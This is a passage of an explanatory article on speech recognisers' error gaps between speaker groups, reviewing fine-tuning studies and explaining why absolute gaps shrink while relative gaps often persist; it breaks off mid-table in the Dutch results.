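# Fine-tuning speech recognisers on underrepresented speakers, and why error gaps narrow without closing

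## What are error gaps between groups of speakers, and what is fine-tuning?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. The programs that do this, called speech recognisers, caption videos, transcribe dictation and detect spoken commands to phones and smart speakers. They make more mistakes for some speaker groups than for others. A speaker group is any set of people who share a recorded trait, such as accent, dialect, gender, age or ethnicity. One of the best-documented gaps affects speakers of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans use and that most American training data underrepresents.

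A common remedy is fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a finished recogniser on recordings of people whose speech it transcribes poorly. Error rates then usually fall, often for every group, but a difference between groups remains. The apparent size of that difference depends on the measure, and one reasonable measure can show it narrowing while another shows it widening.

### From sound to text

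Most recognisers first convert the sound wave into a grid of numbers called a log-mel spectrum. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes how the software takes a 25-millisecond window of sound every 10 milliseconds and measures the energy in each of 80 or 128 frequency bands. Each window becomes one column of the grid, so one second of speech fills a hundred columns.

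A neural network called the encoder then converts these columns into a shorter sequence of vectors, each of which summarises a stretch of sound in its context. A second network, the decoder, produces the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the encoder's output and the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. OpenAI's Whisper models, which appear throughout this research, have this design. The original versions were trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. Some recognisers, such as wav2vec 2.0, have no decoder of this kind and predict characters directly from the encoder's output. The newest ones pass that output to a large language model already trained on text.

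In all these designs, training sets the weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers in the network, using audio paired with the correct words. Pronunciations that are common in the training data affect the weights more than rare ones do. Jurafsky and Martin note that speech is easier to recognise when the training data contained the speaker's own dialect. It is also easier when people read aloud than when they chat, and in a quiet room than on a noisy street.

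### Counting errors

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a human transcript and finds the smallest number of edits that separates the two:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words actually spoken. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) gives an example with all three kinds of error, in which the speaker says "some things are worth noting" and the recogniser returns "something worth nothing period". One way to score this is to count "something" as a substitution for "some", "things" and "are" as deletions, "worth" as correct, "nothing" as a substitution for "noting", and "period" as an insertion. This gives five errors against five spoken words, a WER of 100%, even though one word is correct. Other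 alignments also need five edits, so they give the same WER but assign the errors to different words. A WER can exceed 100% because inserted words add to the errors but not to N.

The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. If a recogniser writes "nothing" for "noting", the WER is 100% because the only word is wrong, while the CER is about 17% because there is one extra letter out of six. Researchers use CER mainly for languages such as Mandarin, which are written without spaces between words.

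Neither measure weighs errors by their consequences. An extra "the" counts as much as a wrong drug name. Wrong drug names do occur in medical dictation, according to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026).

Error rates from different collections of recordings are also a poor basis for comparing groups. Jurafsky and Martin list rough WERs of 1.4% for clean audiobook recordings, 5.8% for telephone calls between strangers, 16.2% for interviews with AAE speakers and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. The interviews differ from the audiobooks in dialect, but they are also conversation rather than reading. To measure how much of the difference in error is due to the speaker group, researchers need recordings that are alike in other respects.

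### Absolute and relative gaps

The absolute gap is the worse-served group's error rate minus the better-served group's, in percentage points. The relative gap is that difference divided by the better-served group's rate.

If a recogniser has a WER of 10% for one group and 20% for another, the absolute gap is 10 percentage points and the relative gap is 100%. If further training lowers the rates to 7% and 14%, the absolute gap shrinks to 7 points but the relative gap is still 100%.

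The absolute gap shows how much extra correcting a speaker in the worse-served group has to do. In a 100-word dictated message, that speaker gets ten more wrong words than the other speaker before the training and seven more after it, so they have three fewer extra errors to fix. The relative gap is the ratio between the two speakers' error counts, and it has not changed, because the speaker in the worse-served group still gets twice as many errors.

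The absolute gap is also much easier to shrink than the relative gap. Suppose, as in the example, that training cuts the better group's WER by 30%. Because the other group started with twice the WER, the absolute gap narrows if that group's WER falls by more than 15%. The relative gap narrows only if it falls by more than 30%. If the fall is between 15% and 30%, one researcher can truthfully report a narrower gap and another a wider one. For this reason, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026), a study of how shrinking a speech model affects different groups, reports both measures at every step.

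Papers calculate the relative gap in different ways, so published percentages are easy to misread. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the difference by the worse group's rate. One of its recognisers had a WER of 14.21% for Black speakers and 6.29% for white speakers, which the paper reports as a relative gap of about 56%. Dividing by the better group's rate, as in the definition above, gives 126%. Other researchers report the ratio of the two rates, which equals the relative gap as defined above plus one, so a ratio of 3.03 is a relative gap of 203%.

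A recogniser can have a small gap of either kind and still be useless. If it gets half of every speaker's words wrong, its gaps are zero, but Lin and colleagues warn against calling such a system fair. Any report of the gaps therefore has to include the error rates themselves.

### Evidence that the gaps exist

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) made the problem widely known. The study tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using audio clips matched on length and on the speaker's age and gender. Averaged over the five systems, the WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, an absolute gap of 16 points and a relative gap of 84%.

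Apple's system, the least accurate, had error rates of 45% for Black speakers and 23% for white speakers; Microsoft's, the most accurate, had 27% and 15%. Apple's absolute gap was nearly double Microsoft's (22 points against 12), but the relative gaps were closer, at 96% and 80%. Average error rates also don't show how often a transcript is unusable. If that means more than half its words are wrong, 23% of the clips from Black speakers had unusable transcripts, compared with only 1.6% of those from white speakers.

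Koenecke and colleagues then examined which part of the recogniser was failing. Vocabulary was not the problem, since 98 to 99% of the words that either group spoke appeared somewhere in each system's output. Grammar and word order were apparently not the problem either, because publicly available language models predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better overall. The most telling test used 206 short phrases that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, word for word. The WER was still roughly twice as high for the Black speakers, at 13% against 7% for Microsoft's system. Because the words were the same, pronunciation and rhythm were the likely causes.

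The errors also varied with dialect. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few AAE features, the median WER was 20%, close to the figures for the white speakers. In Princeville, North Carolina, where AAE features were four times as dense, it was 38%. One weakness of the design is that region and equipment varied along with race. All the white speakers came from California, all the Black speakers came from the eastern United States, and the Princeville interviews were on cassette tape. Koenecke and colleagues thought these differences were unlikely to change the main result.

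In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) studied African American users and found that recognition failures left them feeling othered.

The systems behind the 2020 figures are long out of date. The main test for current systems is Fair-Speech, a dataset that Veliche and colleagues at Meta released in 2024. It holds about 26,500 voice commands from 593 paid speakers in the United States, who reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, income bracket and first language. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine recognisers on it, and all nine had a higher WER for Black speakers than for any of the other six ethnic groups.

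| Recogniser | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 41.59% | 26.25% | 15.3 | 58% |
| Whisper small | 18.57% | 10.48% | 8.1 | 77% |
| Whisper medium | 12.42% | 9.85% | 2.6 | 26% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.25% | 9.42% | 0.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 11.01% | 3.00% | 8.0 | 267% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.45% | 2.79% | 5.7 | 203% |
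| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 11.65% | 4.90% | 6.8 | 138% |
| Granite-Speech 2B | 13.41% | 9.96% | 3.5 | 35% |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 12.09% | 7.57% | 4.5 | 60% |

Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, a recogniser built around a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, has the lowest WER of the nine for Black speakers. It also has one of the largest relative gaps, because its WER for white speakers is only 2.79%. Ginjala and colleagues call this gap the largest in their comparison, though by their own figures the smaller Qwen3 model's is larger. wav2vec 2.0 has a modest relative gap but gets two in five of a Black speaker's words wrong.

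Whisper large-v3 seems to be an exception only when Black speakers are compared with white speakers, where the difference is too small to separate from chance. Compared with Asian speakers, whose WER is 3.27%, Black speakers have a relative gap of 213%. Results for Whisper small also differ between two studies that used the same dataset. Veliche and colleagues found a WER of 4.51% for white speakers and 16.99% for Black speakers, a relative gap of 277%. The newer study found 10.48% and 18.57%, a relative gap of 77%. Differences in decoding settings, or in how each team cleaned the text before scoring, could explain the discrepancy. Whatever the cause, the Whisper rows of the table deserve less trust than the rest.

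Two features of Fair-Speech make its results harder to interpret. According to the dataset's makers, participants made up their own commands in response to broad prompts, so wording could differ between groups. Ginjala and colleagues instead describe the speakers as all reading the same sentences, which would rule out such differences. The groups also differ in make-up. Among the Black speakers, for instance, men contributed many more recordings than women.

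*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem by comparing only sets of speakers who match on every recorded trait but one. In the raw data, men's WER was about double women's, and people aged 31 to 45 had an odd disadvantage. Both differences disappeared after matching, but the disadvantage of Black speakers remained in all three recognisers tested. This is about the firmest evidence from Fair-Speech, although matching cannot account for unrecorded traits.

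They also explain why small gaps are hard to establish. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so the sample size that matters is the number of speakers. A group's WER should also be an average over speakers, so that a few talkative people don't dominate it. By their estimate, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 35 speakers per group when individual speakers' rates vary by about 15 points, and detecting a 5-point difference takes four times as many. Fair-Speech has 180 Black and 124 white speakers, but only 17 of Middle Eastern or North African background. Ginjala and colleagues computed their margins of error by resampling recordings, not speakers, which probably makes those margins too narrow.

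### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a pretrained model, which is a recogniser, or just a speech encoder, that has already learned from a large general collection of audio. Training from scratch would take thousands of hours of transcribed speech, which few speaker groups have. A model that already handles most English may need only a small fraction of that to adjust to a new accent.

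The developers next choose a demographic subset, meaning the recordings in a dataset from one speaker group, or a combination of subsets. Each recording needs a human transcript. They split the recordings into a training part, a validation part for monitoring progress and a test part for the final score, with each speaker in only one part. Otherwise the model could score higher on the test because it had trained on the same voices.

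Training proceeds in small batches. For each recording the model assigns a probability to every token of the correct transcript, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = − Σ log p(correct token | audio, preceding tokens)

A correct token adds 0.1 to the loss if the model assigns it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the model assigns it 0.1. Recognisers without a decoder use a related loss that adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line up the characters with the sound. Training uses these losses instead of WER because WER changes in jumps, as words go from wrong to right, so it can't be used to work out which small adjustments would help.

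The training program then computes how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model's weights. Developers keep it low in fine-tuning so that the weights stay near their original values. Large steps on a small dataset can cause forgetting, which is a loss of accuracy on the kinds of speech the model handled before. Developers can also freeze the original weights and train only small added components called adapters. Kolluri and colleagues did this with a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of eight recordings and at most four passes through 100 hours of English. Their adapters had about 1.5 million trainable weights and were attached to a language model with three billion weights.

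After a while the model starts to fit quirks of the training recordings, and its accuracy on other speech stops improving. Developers therefore measure the error on the validation part at intervals, usually as a single WER for all speakers together, and stop training when it no longer falls. Neither the loss nor this stopping rule includes the gap between groups. Kolluri and colleagues, whose procedure used no group labels, found that adapters lowered the WER of every ethnic group in Fair-Speech but raised the ratio between Black and Asian speakers' rates.

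The loss is an average over the training recordings, so each group counts according to its share of them. Training on one group gives that group all the weight, pooling every available recording weights each group by its number of recordings, and a balanced mix weights all groups equally. If developers pooled all of Fair-Speech, for example, Black speakers would supply 29% of the recordings and Middle Eastern and North African speakers under 3%. A balanced mix would give each of the seven ethnic groups 14%, but the smallest group has only 749 recordings, so the developers would have to discard four fifths of the collection or repeat the small groups' recordings many times.

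### Why more data seemed the obvious cure

The case for fine-tuning on underrepresented speakers assumes that a shortage of recordings causes the error gaps. A recogniser learns to link sounds to words from examples, so when a group supplies few of them, it learns that group's pronunciations poorly and makes more errors. Adding the missing recordings should then remove those extra errors. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues named too little audio from Black speakers as the likely reason for the gap, and proposed better collection of African American English and other nonstandard varieties. Lin and colleagues describe more diverse data as the primary remedy in the research that developed around such findings.

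The diagnosis is plausible, and the test with identical phrases supports part of it by showing that the problem lies in the sound of the speech. But it was still an inference, because the five companies' training data were not public and nobody outside could check how much AAE the systems had learned from. An error gap that comes from the sound of the speech could also have other causes, such as worse microphones or faster talk.

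Researchers can test whether a shortage of recordings from a group causes its error gap by fine-tuning on more of that group's speech and measuring the gap again. If it does, the relative gap should shrink as well as the absolute one, and should keep shrinking as more recordings are added. The group's own speech should also reduce its errors more than the same number of hours from other speakers.

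## What did the first fine-tuning experiments find?

Artie, a Los Angeles company, and Facebook ran two early fine-tuning experiments, in 2020 and 2021 respectively. In both, fine-tuning lowered the error rate for every group the researchers measured. Most absolute gaps between groups narrowed, but some relative gaps narrowed while others widened. The recognisers are now obsolete, but the experiments are still useful because they tested different approaches. Artie's researchers trained on one group at a time, and Facebook's trained on everyone together.

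### Accents in the Artie Bias Corpus

In *Artie Bias Corpus* (2020), Meyer, Rauchenstein and colleagues assembled a test set of 1,712 short recordings, about 2.4 hours in total, from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of volunteer recordings. Ardila, Branson and colleagues explain in *Common Voice* (2019) that volunteers read sentences from a screen, and other volunteers vote on whether the audio matches the text. Readers can state their age, gender and accent but don't have to. Meyer and colleagues took every English test clip with at least one of these labels, listened to the clips again and discarded about a tenth.

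The resulting test set has 1,431 clips from men and only 257 from women. It has 558 clips from speakers with US accents, 264 from speakers with Indian accents and 131 from speakers with accents from England, while a third of the clips have no accent label. The groups also read different sentences, because Common Voice removes repeated sentences from its test portion. *AfriBED* (2026), which introduces a similar dataset for two African languages, calls the Artie corpus the most popular of its kind but criticises comparisons between groups that read different sentences as unfair. Differences in sentence difficulty should mostly average out over hundreds of sentences, and any remaining difference matters more for a gap of three points than for one of nineteen.

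The recogniser was DeepSpeech, a six-layer open-source network. Mozilla had trained it on audiobooks and two collections of telephone calls, in which North American English dominates. Meyer and colleagues scored it by character error rate (CER) so that others could apply their method to other languages.

They then fine-tuned it in two stages. In the pooled stage, they trained the model on all 62,718 clips in Common Voice's English training portion, labelled or not, to adapt it to the dataset's speaking style and background noise. They made 100 passes through the clips at a learning rate of 0.00001. In the single-group stage, they made five copies of the pooled model and trained each for 20 more passes, at a tenth of that learning rate, on clips from one group: men, women, or speakers with a US, Indian or English accent. No speaker appears in both the training and test portions.

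| Training | CER, US | CER, Indian | CER, English | Absolute gap, Indian and US (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original DeepSpeech) | 21.50% | 40.50% | 25.06% | 19.0 | 88% |
| Pooled | 19.96% | 34.45% | 22.05% | 14.5 | 73% |
| Pooled, then US only | 18.90% | 33.48% | 21.26% | 14.6 | 77% |
| Pooled, then Indian only | 19.44% | 32.77% | 21.65% | 13.3 | 69% |
| Pooled, then English only | 19.33% | 33.90% | 21.07% | 14.6 | 75% |

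Pooled training followed by Indian-only training cut the absolute gap in character error rate between Indian and US speakers from 19.0 points to 13.3, and the relative gap from 88% to 69%. The recogniser still got a third of the Indian speakers' characters wrong.

Most of the narrowing came from the pooled stage. It lowered the Indian speakers' CER by 6.05 points, and Indian-only training lowered it by another 1.68. Only 7% of the pooled clips were labelled as Indian-accented and 40% as US-accented, yet the CER fell by 15% for Indian speakers and 7% for US speakers. DeepSpeech had already been trained on a lot of American English, so it probably had less to learn from the US clips.

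### How much did a group's own recordings add?

Part of any improvement for a group is a shared gain, which the group would also get if the model trained on other groups' recordings of the same kind. The rest is a group-specific gain, which comes only from training the model on that group's own speakers. The single-group stage allows separate estimates of the two.

Training only on US speakers lowered the Indian speakers' CER by 0.97 points, while training on their own recordings lowered it by 1.68 points. By that comparison, more than half of the improvement at this stage was shared, and the group-specific gain was 0.71 points. But the US-only model trained on over five times as many clips (24,788, against 4,527 Indian ones). The 5,238 clips from speakers with English accents are a closer match in quantity. Training on those lowered the Indian speakers' CER by 0.55 points, which puts the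 group-specific gain at 1.13 points, or two thirds of the improvement.

A group's own speech therefore appears to help it more than a similar amount of other speech. Each of the three accent groups also had its lowest error rate after training on its own recordings, although the margin over the next-best model was only 0.2 to 0.7 points. Women were an exception, with a CER of 25.91% after female-only training and 25.80% after male-only training. Even the larger estimate for Indian speakers is small compared with the 14.5-point gap that remained after pooled training.

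The group-specific gain may have been small because the Indian-only stage added no new recordings. It used 4,527 clips, or roughly six hours of speech if they were as long on average as the test clips. All of them were already in the pool, and the model had trained on them 100 times. The experiment therefore measures the effect of giving familiar recordings more weight. Recordings of new Indian speakers might have helped more.

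The size of the shared gain is uncertain too. Every error rate in the table fell during the single-group stage, whichever group supplied the clips. Some of that drop could come from training for longer at a lower learning rate. Meyer and colleagues could not measure how much, because they did not train a comparison model on the whole pool for the same 20 extra passes.

### The gender gap and statistical significance

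The gap between men and women went the other way and was wider after fine-tuning than before.

| Training | CER, men | CER, women | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original DeepSpeech) | 27.40% | 30.14% | 2.74 | 10% |
| Pooled | 23.70% | 27.25% | 3.55 | 15% |
| Pooled, then men only | 22.69% | 25.80% | 3.11 | 14% |
| Pooled, then women only | 23.09% | 25.91% | 2.82 | 12% |

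Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if there is less than a 5% probability that chance alone would produce one at least as large. For the original model that probability, the p-value, was 0.061, so Meyer and colleagues reported no evidence of a gender bias. After pooled training it was 0.042, and they concluded that they had accidentally created a significant bias, which they attributed to the larger amount of male speech in Common Voice.

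Pooled training helped both groups, lowering CER by 3.70 points for men and 2.89 for women, so the gap grew by only 0.81 points. The p-value for the gap fell below 5%, but that doesn't show that the increase itself was more than chance. The larger share of male clips is also a doubtful explanation for the increase. Men supplied only 57% of the clips with a male or female label, and male-only training helped women as much as female-only training did. The gap was smaller after female-only training because men gained less from it.

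Neither p-value is very reliable, because the test treated every clip as independent, even when several came from the same person. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, simulated two groups with the same true error rate, each with 100 speakers and 50 clips per speaker. When speakers varied widely, a comparison that ignored who was speaking found a significant difference in 42.6% of the simulations, instead of the expected 5%.

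They found the same problem in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The simple comparison showed men doing significantly better than women on one test set and significantly worse on another, but neither difference was still significant once the analysis allowed for variation between speakers. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (2026) likewise traces LibriSpeech's gender gaps largely to individual speakers and the sentences they read.

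The Artie test set is also too small for this question. By a rule of thumb that Herron and colleagues worked out for WER, detecting a gap of 3.55 points takes nearly 280 speakers per group. The test set has only 257 clips from women, and some of those may come from the same person. This objection applies much less to the difference between US and Indian speakers, because that difference was 19 points, with a p-value of about 10⁻³¹.

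Small samples also explain why some of the improvements were not significant. After pooled training, only men and Indian speakers had improved significantly on the original model. Women and US speakers had also done so after the single-group stage, but the improvement for speakers with English accents was never significant. Their CER fell by 16%, from 25.06% to 21.07%, proportionally more than the 12% fall for US speakers, but 131 clips were too few to distinguish that improvement from chance.

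All these tests compared a fine-tuned model with the original DeepSpeech. Meyer and colleagues did not test whether the single-group models beat the pooled one or whether the accent gap had shrunk, so the group-specific gains above are reported without a margin of error. They also warned that background noise might differ by region, which could distort a comparison of accents.

Later recognisers do far better on these clips without any fine-tuning. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced Whisper, reports a WER of 6.2% for Whisper large-v2 and 24.5% for a wav2vec 2.0 model. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers on a recent edition of Common Voice and found almost no gender gap with most of them.

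Their accent results varied much more. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had a WER of 5.8% for US speakers and 7.8% for Indian speakers, a gap of 2.0 points, or 34% in relative terms. Whisper large-v3 had 7.5% and 19.0%, a gap of 11.5 points, or 153%. That relative gap is wider than DeepSpeech's was before fine-tuning. Half of Whisper's errors on the Indian speakers were insertions, many of them phrases it repeated over and over.

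### Pooled training on Casual Conversations

Facebook's experiment used far more speech and much stronger recognisers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition: Casual Conversations dataset transcriptions*. The dataset contains about 45,000 one-minute videos of 3,011 people in the United States, whom Facebook paid to chat on camera. After cutting out the interviewers, the researchers had 573 hours of speech.

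Participants stated their own age and gender, and annotators judged their skin tone from the videos. The annotators used the Fitzpatrick scale, according to *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), which introduced the videos. The scale has six types, from very pale (I) to very dark (VI), based on how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Skin tone has no direct effect on speech. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, who had no labels for accent or dialect, used it because skin tone labels already existed and might correlate with characteristics that do affect recognition.

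Before any fine-tuning, they compared four recognisers. One was trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks. The "supervised" model was trained on 14,000 hours of social media videos with human transcripts. The "semi-supervised" model was trained on over two million hours of videos, nearly all transcribed by larger models. The "teacher", the last of those larger models, had one billion parameters and was trained on the same quantity of video.

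| Recogniser | WER, women | WER, men | Gender gap (points) | Relative gender gap | Skin-type gap (points) | Relative skin-type gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 31.8% | 37.1% | 5.3 | 16% | 10.0 | 37% |
| Video, supervised | 11.9% | 16.3% | 4.4 | 37% | 3.8 | 34% |
| Video, semi-supervised | 8.5% | 11.3% | 2.8 | 32% | 2.6 | 33% |
| Video, teacher | 7.5% | 9.9% | 2.4 | 33% | 2.1 | 30% |

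The skin-type gap is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among the six skin types. The published relative gaps, used here, sometimes differ by a point from those calculated from the rounded error rates.

Men had a higher error rate than women with all four recognisers, and each difference was significant. The significance test resampled whole speakers, which avoids the flaw in Artie's test. Age made little difference. The LibriSpeech model had the widest absolute gender gap but the narrowest relative one, because its error rate was high for everyone.

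The model trained on more than two million hours of video had an overall WER of 9.8%, compared with 13.9% for the model trained on 14,000 hours. The absolute gender gap was more than a third smaller, but the relative gap fell only from 37% to 32%, and the relative skin-type gap barely changed. The two models also differed in more than their data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra hours. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found fewer significant differences between skin types with the video models than with the LibriSpeech model, and suggested that more diverse training data explained this.

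They then fine-tuned the supervised and semi-supervised models on 248 hours of Casual Conversations. The dataset's terms allowed them to use the labels only for evaluation, so they pooled all the speakers. They tested the models on another 295 hours.

| Recogniser | WER, all | WER, women | WER, men | Gender gap (points) | Relative gender gap | Skin-type gap (points) | Relative skin-type gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
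| Supervised | 11.8% | 9.8% | 14.2% | 4.4 | 45% | 2.9 | 30% |
| Supervised, fine-tuned | 8.1% | 6.8% | 9.6% | 2.8 | 42% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Semi-supervised | 8.4% | 7.1% | 9.8% | 2.7 | 37% | 2.4 | 35% |
| Semi-supervised, fine-tuned | 7.2% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 2.5 | 42% | 2.0 | 34% |

Every absolute gap narrowed, but two relative gaps grew and two shrank. Fine-tuning reduced the WER by nearly the same proportion for women and men, by 31% and 32% with the supervised model and by 15% and 13% with the semi-supervised model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on recordings of the same kind had not reduced the relative differences, and that doing more of it might not resolve them.

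The changes in the relative gender gap, 3 points down and 5 points up, are small enough to treat as no clear change. The same supervised model had a gap of 37% on the whole dataset and 45% on the test portion. Comparisons before and after fine-tuning are steadier because they use the same speakers, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues published no margins of error for them.

The skin-type figures are even harder to interpret because the worst-served type can change. With the supervised model, it changed from type IV to type III after fine-tuning. The published relative gap rose from 30% to 33%, but the first figure compares types IV and I, and the second compares types III and I. The gap between types IV and I fell from 30% to about 27%, while the gap between types III and I rose from about 28% to 33%.

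Error rates also don't rise steadily from light skin to dark. After fine-tuning, the supervised model's WER was lowest for type I (6.7%), followed by the two darkest types, V (7.3%) and VI (7.8%). Types II, III and IV all had higher rates. These results therefore can't be used as a proxy for the gap between Black and white speakers that Koenecke and colleagues measured.

The results are evidence against a simple link between a group's share of the fine-tuning data and its error rate. Speakers with type I skin supplied only 10 of the 248 hours, the least of any type, and had the lowest WER both before and after fine-tuning. But nobody knew how many speakers of each type were in the original video data, so a shortage of some types there could still have contributed to the differences in WER.

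Women did worse in the Artie test, but men did worse here. To explain men's higher error rate in Fair-Speech, Veliche and colleagues cited sociolinguistic research showing that women tend to use more standard speech, but the gap in error rates disappeared once Herron and colleagues matched the speakers. In their literature review, *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?*, Ngueajio and Washington (2022) wrongly report that women did worst on Casual Conversations.

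### What can the two designs show?

Artie trained separate models for separate groups, so only its results can distinguish shared gains from group-specific ones. Facebook pooled its training data, so its results can't show what 248 hours of men's speech alone would have done for men. But Facebook's test set was more than a hundred times as long, and its recognisers were much more accurate to begin with, so its results give better evidence of what happens to gaps when a good recogniser gets more training on speech from all groups.

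The relative gap between US and Indian speakers shrank clearly in Artie's experiment, but none of the relative gaps in Facebook's did. This may be because DeepSpeech had been trained on little Indian English, so even a few hours of it helped a lot, whereas Facebook's video models had already been trained on a wide range of speakers. Artie's gender results fit this explanation, since DeepSpeech's original training data was fairly balanced between men and women, and fine-tuning didn't shrink the relative gap between them. But the two experiments also used different recognisers, speaking styles and error measures, so comparing them can't confirm the explanation.

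Neither team varied only the amount of speech from one group, so their results can't show whether a gap keeps shrinking as recordings are added. Both also tested in-domain (on recordings from the same collection as the fine-tuning data), so some of the improvement may come from the models adapting to that collection's microphones, topics and speaking style rather than to the speakers' voices.

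## How much does fine-tuning help with large pretrained models?

Large pretrained models such as Whisper make far fewer errors than DeepSpeech did, but fine-tuning can still lower their error rates sharply. In a 2025 Dutch experiment, fine-tuning cut the word error rate by four fifths for native children and two thirds for non-native adults. The absolute gap between the two groups nearly halved, while the relative gap almost tripled. Researchers who trained only on the group with the higher error rate, such as a team at Google, generally saw both gaps shrink.

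### Native children and non-native adults in Dutch

The recordings for the Dutch experiment came from JASMIN-CGN. *Recording Speech of Children, Non-Natives and Elderly People for HLT Applications* (2008) describes this collection as an extension of the Spoken Dutch Corpus (CGN) to the three groups named in its title. The participants read aloud and also talked to a machine.

Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025), in *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, fine-tuned Whisper large-v2 on speech from four groups: native children, non-native children, non-native adults and elderly native speakers. They trained models on single groups and on all the groups together, then tested every model on every group. They split the data into ten parts, or folds, and tested on each fold in turn, using a model trained without it.

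| Training | WER, native children | WER, non-native adults | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Whisper) | 26.12% | 42.07% | 16.0 | 61% |
| All four groups | 4.98% | 13.95% | 9.0 | 180% |

A non-native adult who dictated 100 words would have had about 42 errors to correct before fine-tuning and 14 afterwards, which is a large practical benefit. The gap between that adult and a native child also narrowed, from 16 errors to 9. But the native children's word error rate fell by 81% and the non-native adults' by only 67%, so the ratio of the adults' rate to the children's rose from 1.6 to 2.8. To keep the ratio at 1.6, the adults' rate would have had to fall to 8%.

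About half of the non-native adults' improvement also appeared when the model trained only on native children. Those children differ from the adults in age and accent, so this shared gain can hardly come from learning how second-language speakers pronounce Dutch. It more likely comes from features shared by recordings in one collection, such as reading material, microphones and transcription conventions. The other half, roughly 14 points of WER, is an estimate of the group-specific gain. It is far larger than the gain of about one point in CER for Indian speakers in the Artie experiment, where the model had already trained on the same clips.

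The JASMIN corpus has no native speakers between their late teens and 65, whose speech Dutch recognisers probably transcribe most accurately. The experiment therefore can't show how far either group's error rate still is from that of these speakers.

### Did the model train on the test speakers?

Shekoufandeh and colleagues do not say whether they kept each speaker's recordings within one fold. If they split the recordings at random, the model had already trained on nearly every voice in the test. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, used the same collection and counted about 18,100 recordings from 45 non-native adults, or about 400 per person. A random split would put about 360 of each person's recordings in every training run.

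Familiar sentences could inflate the results even more than familiar voices, if several people in JASMIN read the same texts. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) measured both effects in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*. They fine-tuned Parakeet, a recogniser with 1.1 billion parameters, on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and Down syndrome. Many of these people recorded the same sentences, so the researchers could sort the test recordings by whether the speaker, the sentence or both had appeared in training.

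| Test recordings | CER before | CER after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New speaker, new sentence | 9.89% | 6.42% | 35% |
| Known speaker, new sentence | 9.32% | 5.02% | 46% |
| New speaker, known sentence | 16.18% | 2.58% | 84% |
| Known speaker, known sentence | 13.87% | 1.45% | 90% |

The improvement was somewhat larger when the training data included the speaker's voice, and much larger when it included the sentence. Length explains some of the larger improvement on repeated sentences, because many of them were short commands. When Nguyen and colleagues compared recordings of similar length, new sentences still had 1.7 times the error rate of sentences in the training data.

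The Dutch reductions of 67% and 81% are larger than either figure for new sentences in this table. Overlap between the Dutch training and test data could explain this, but so could the differences in language, model and speakers. The comparison is still a reason to treat the Dutch gains as an upper limit for new speakers saying new sentences. It is harder to guess how any overlap affected the gap, because familiar voices or texts might have helped one group more than the other.

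### Training on standard Dutch instead

Patel and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper small on about 430 hours of native adult speech from the original Spoken Dutch Corpus and used JASMIN only for testing, so no such overlap could occur.

| Type of speech | Training | WER, native children | WER, non-native adults | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | None | 40.3% | 58.1% | 17.8 | 44% |
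| Reading aloud | Standard Dutch | 40.9% | 60.8% | 19.9 | 49% |
| Talking to a machine | None | 54.5% | 73.1% | 18.6 | 34% |
| Talking to a machine | Standard Dutch | 43.5% | 58.3% | 14.8 | 34% |

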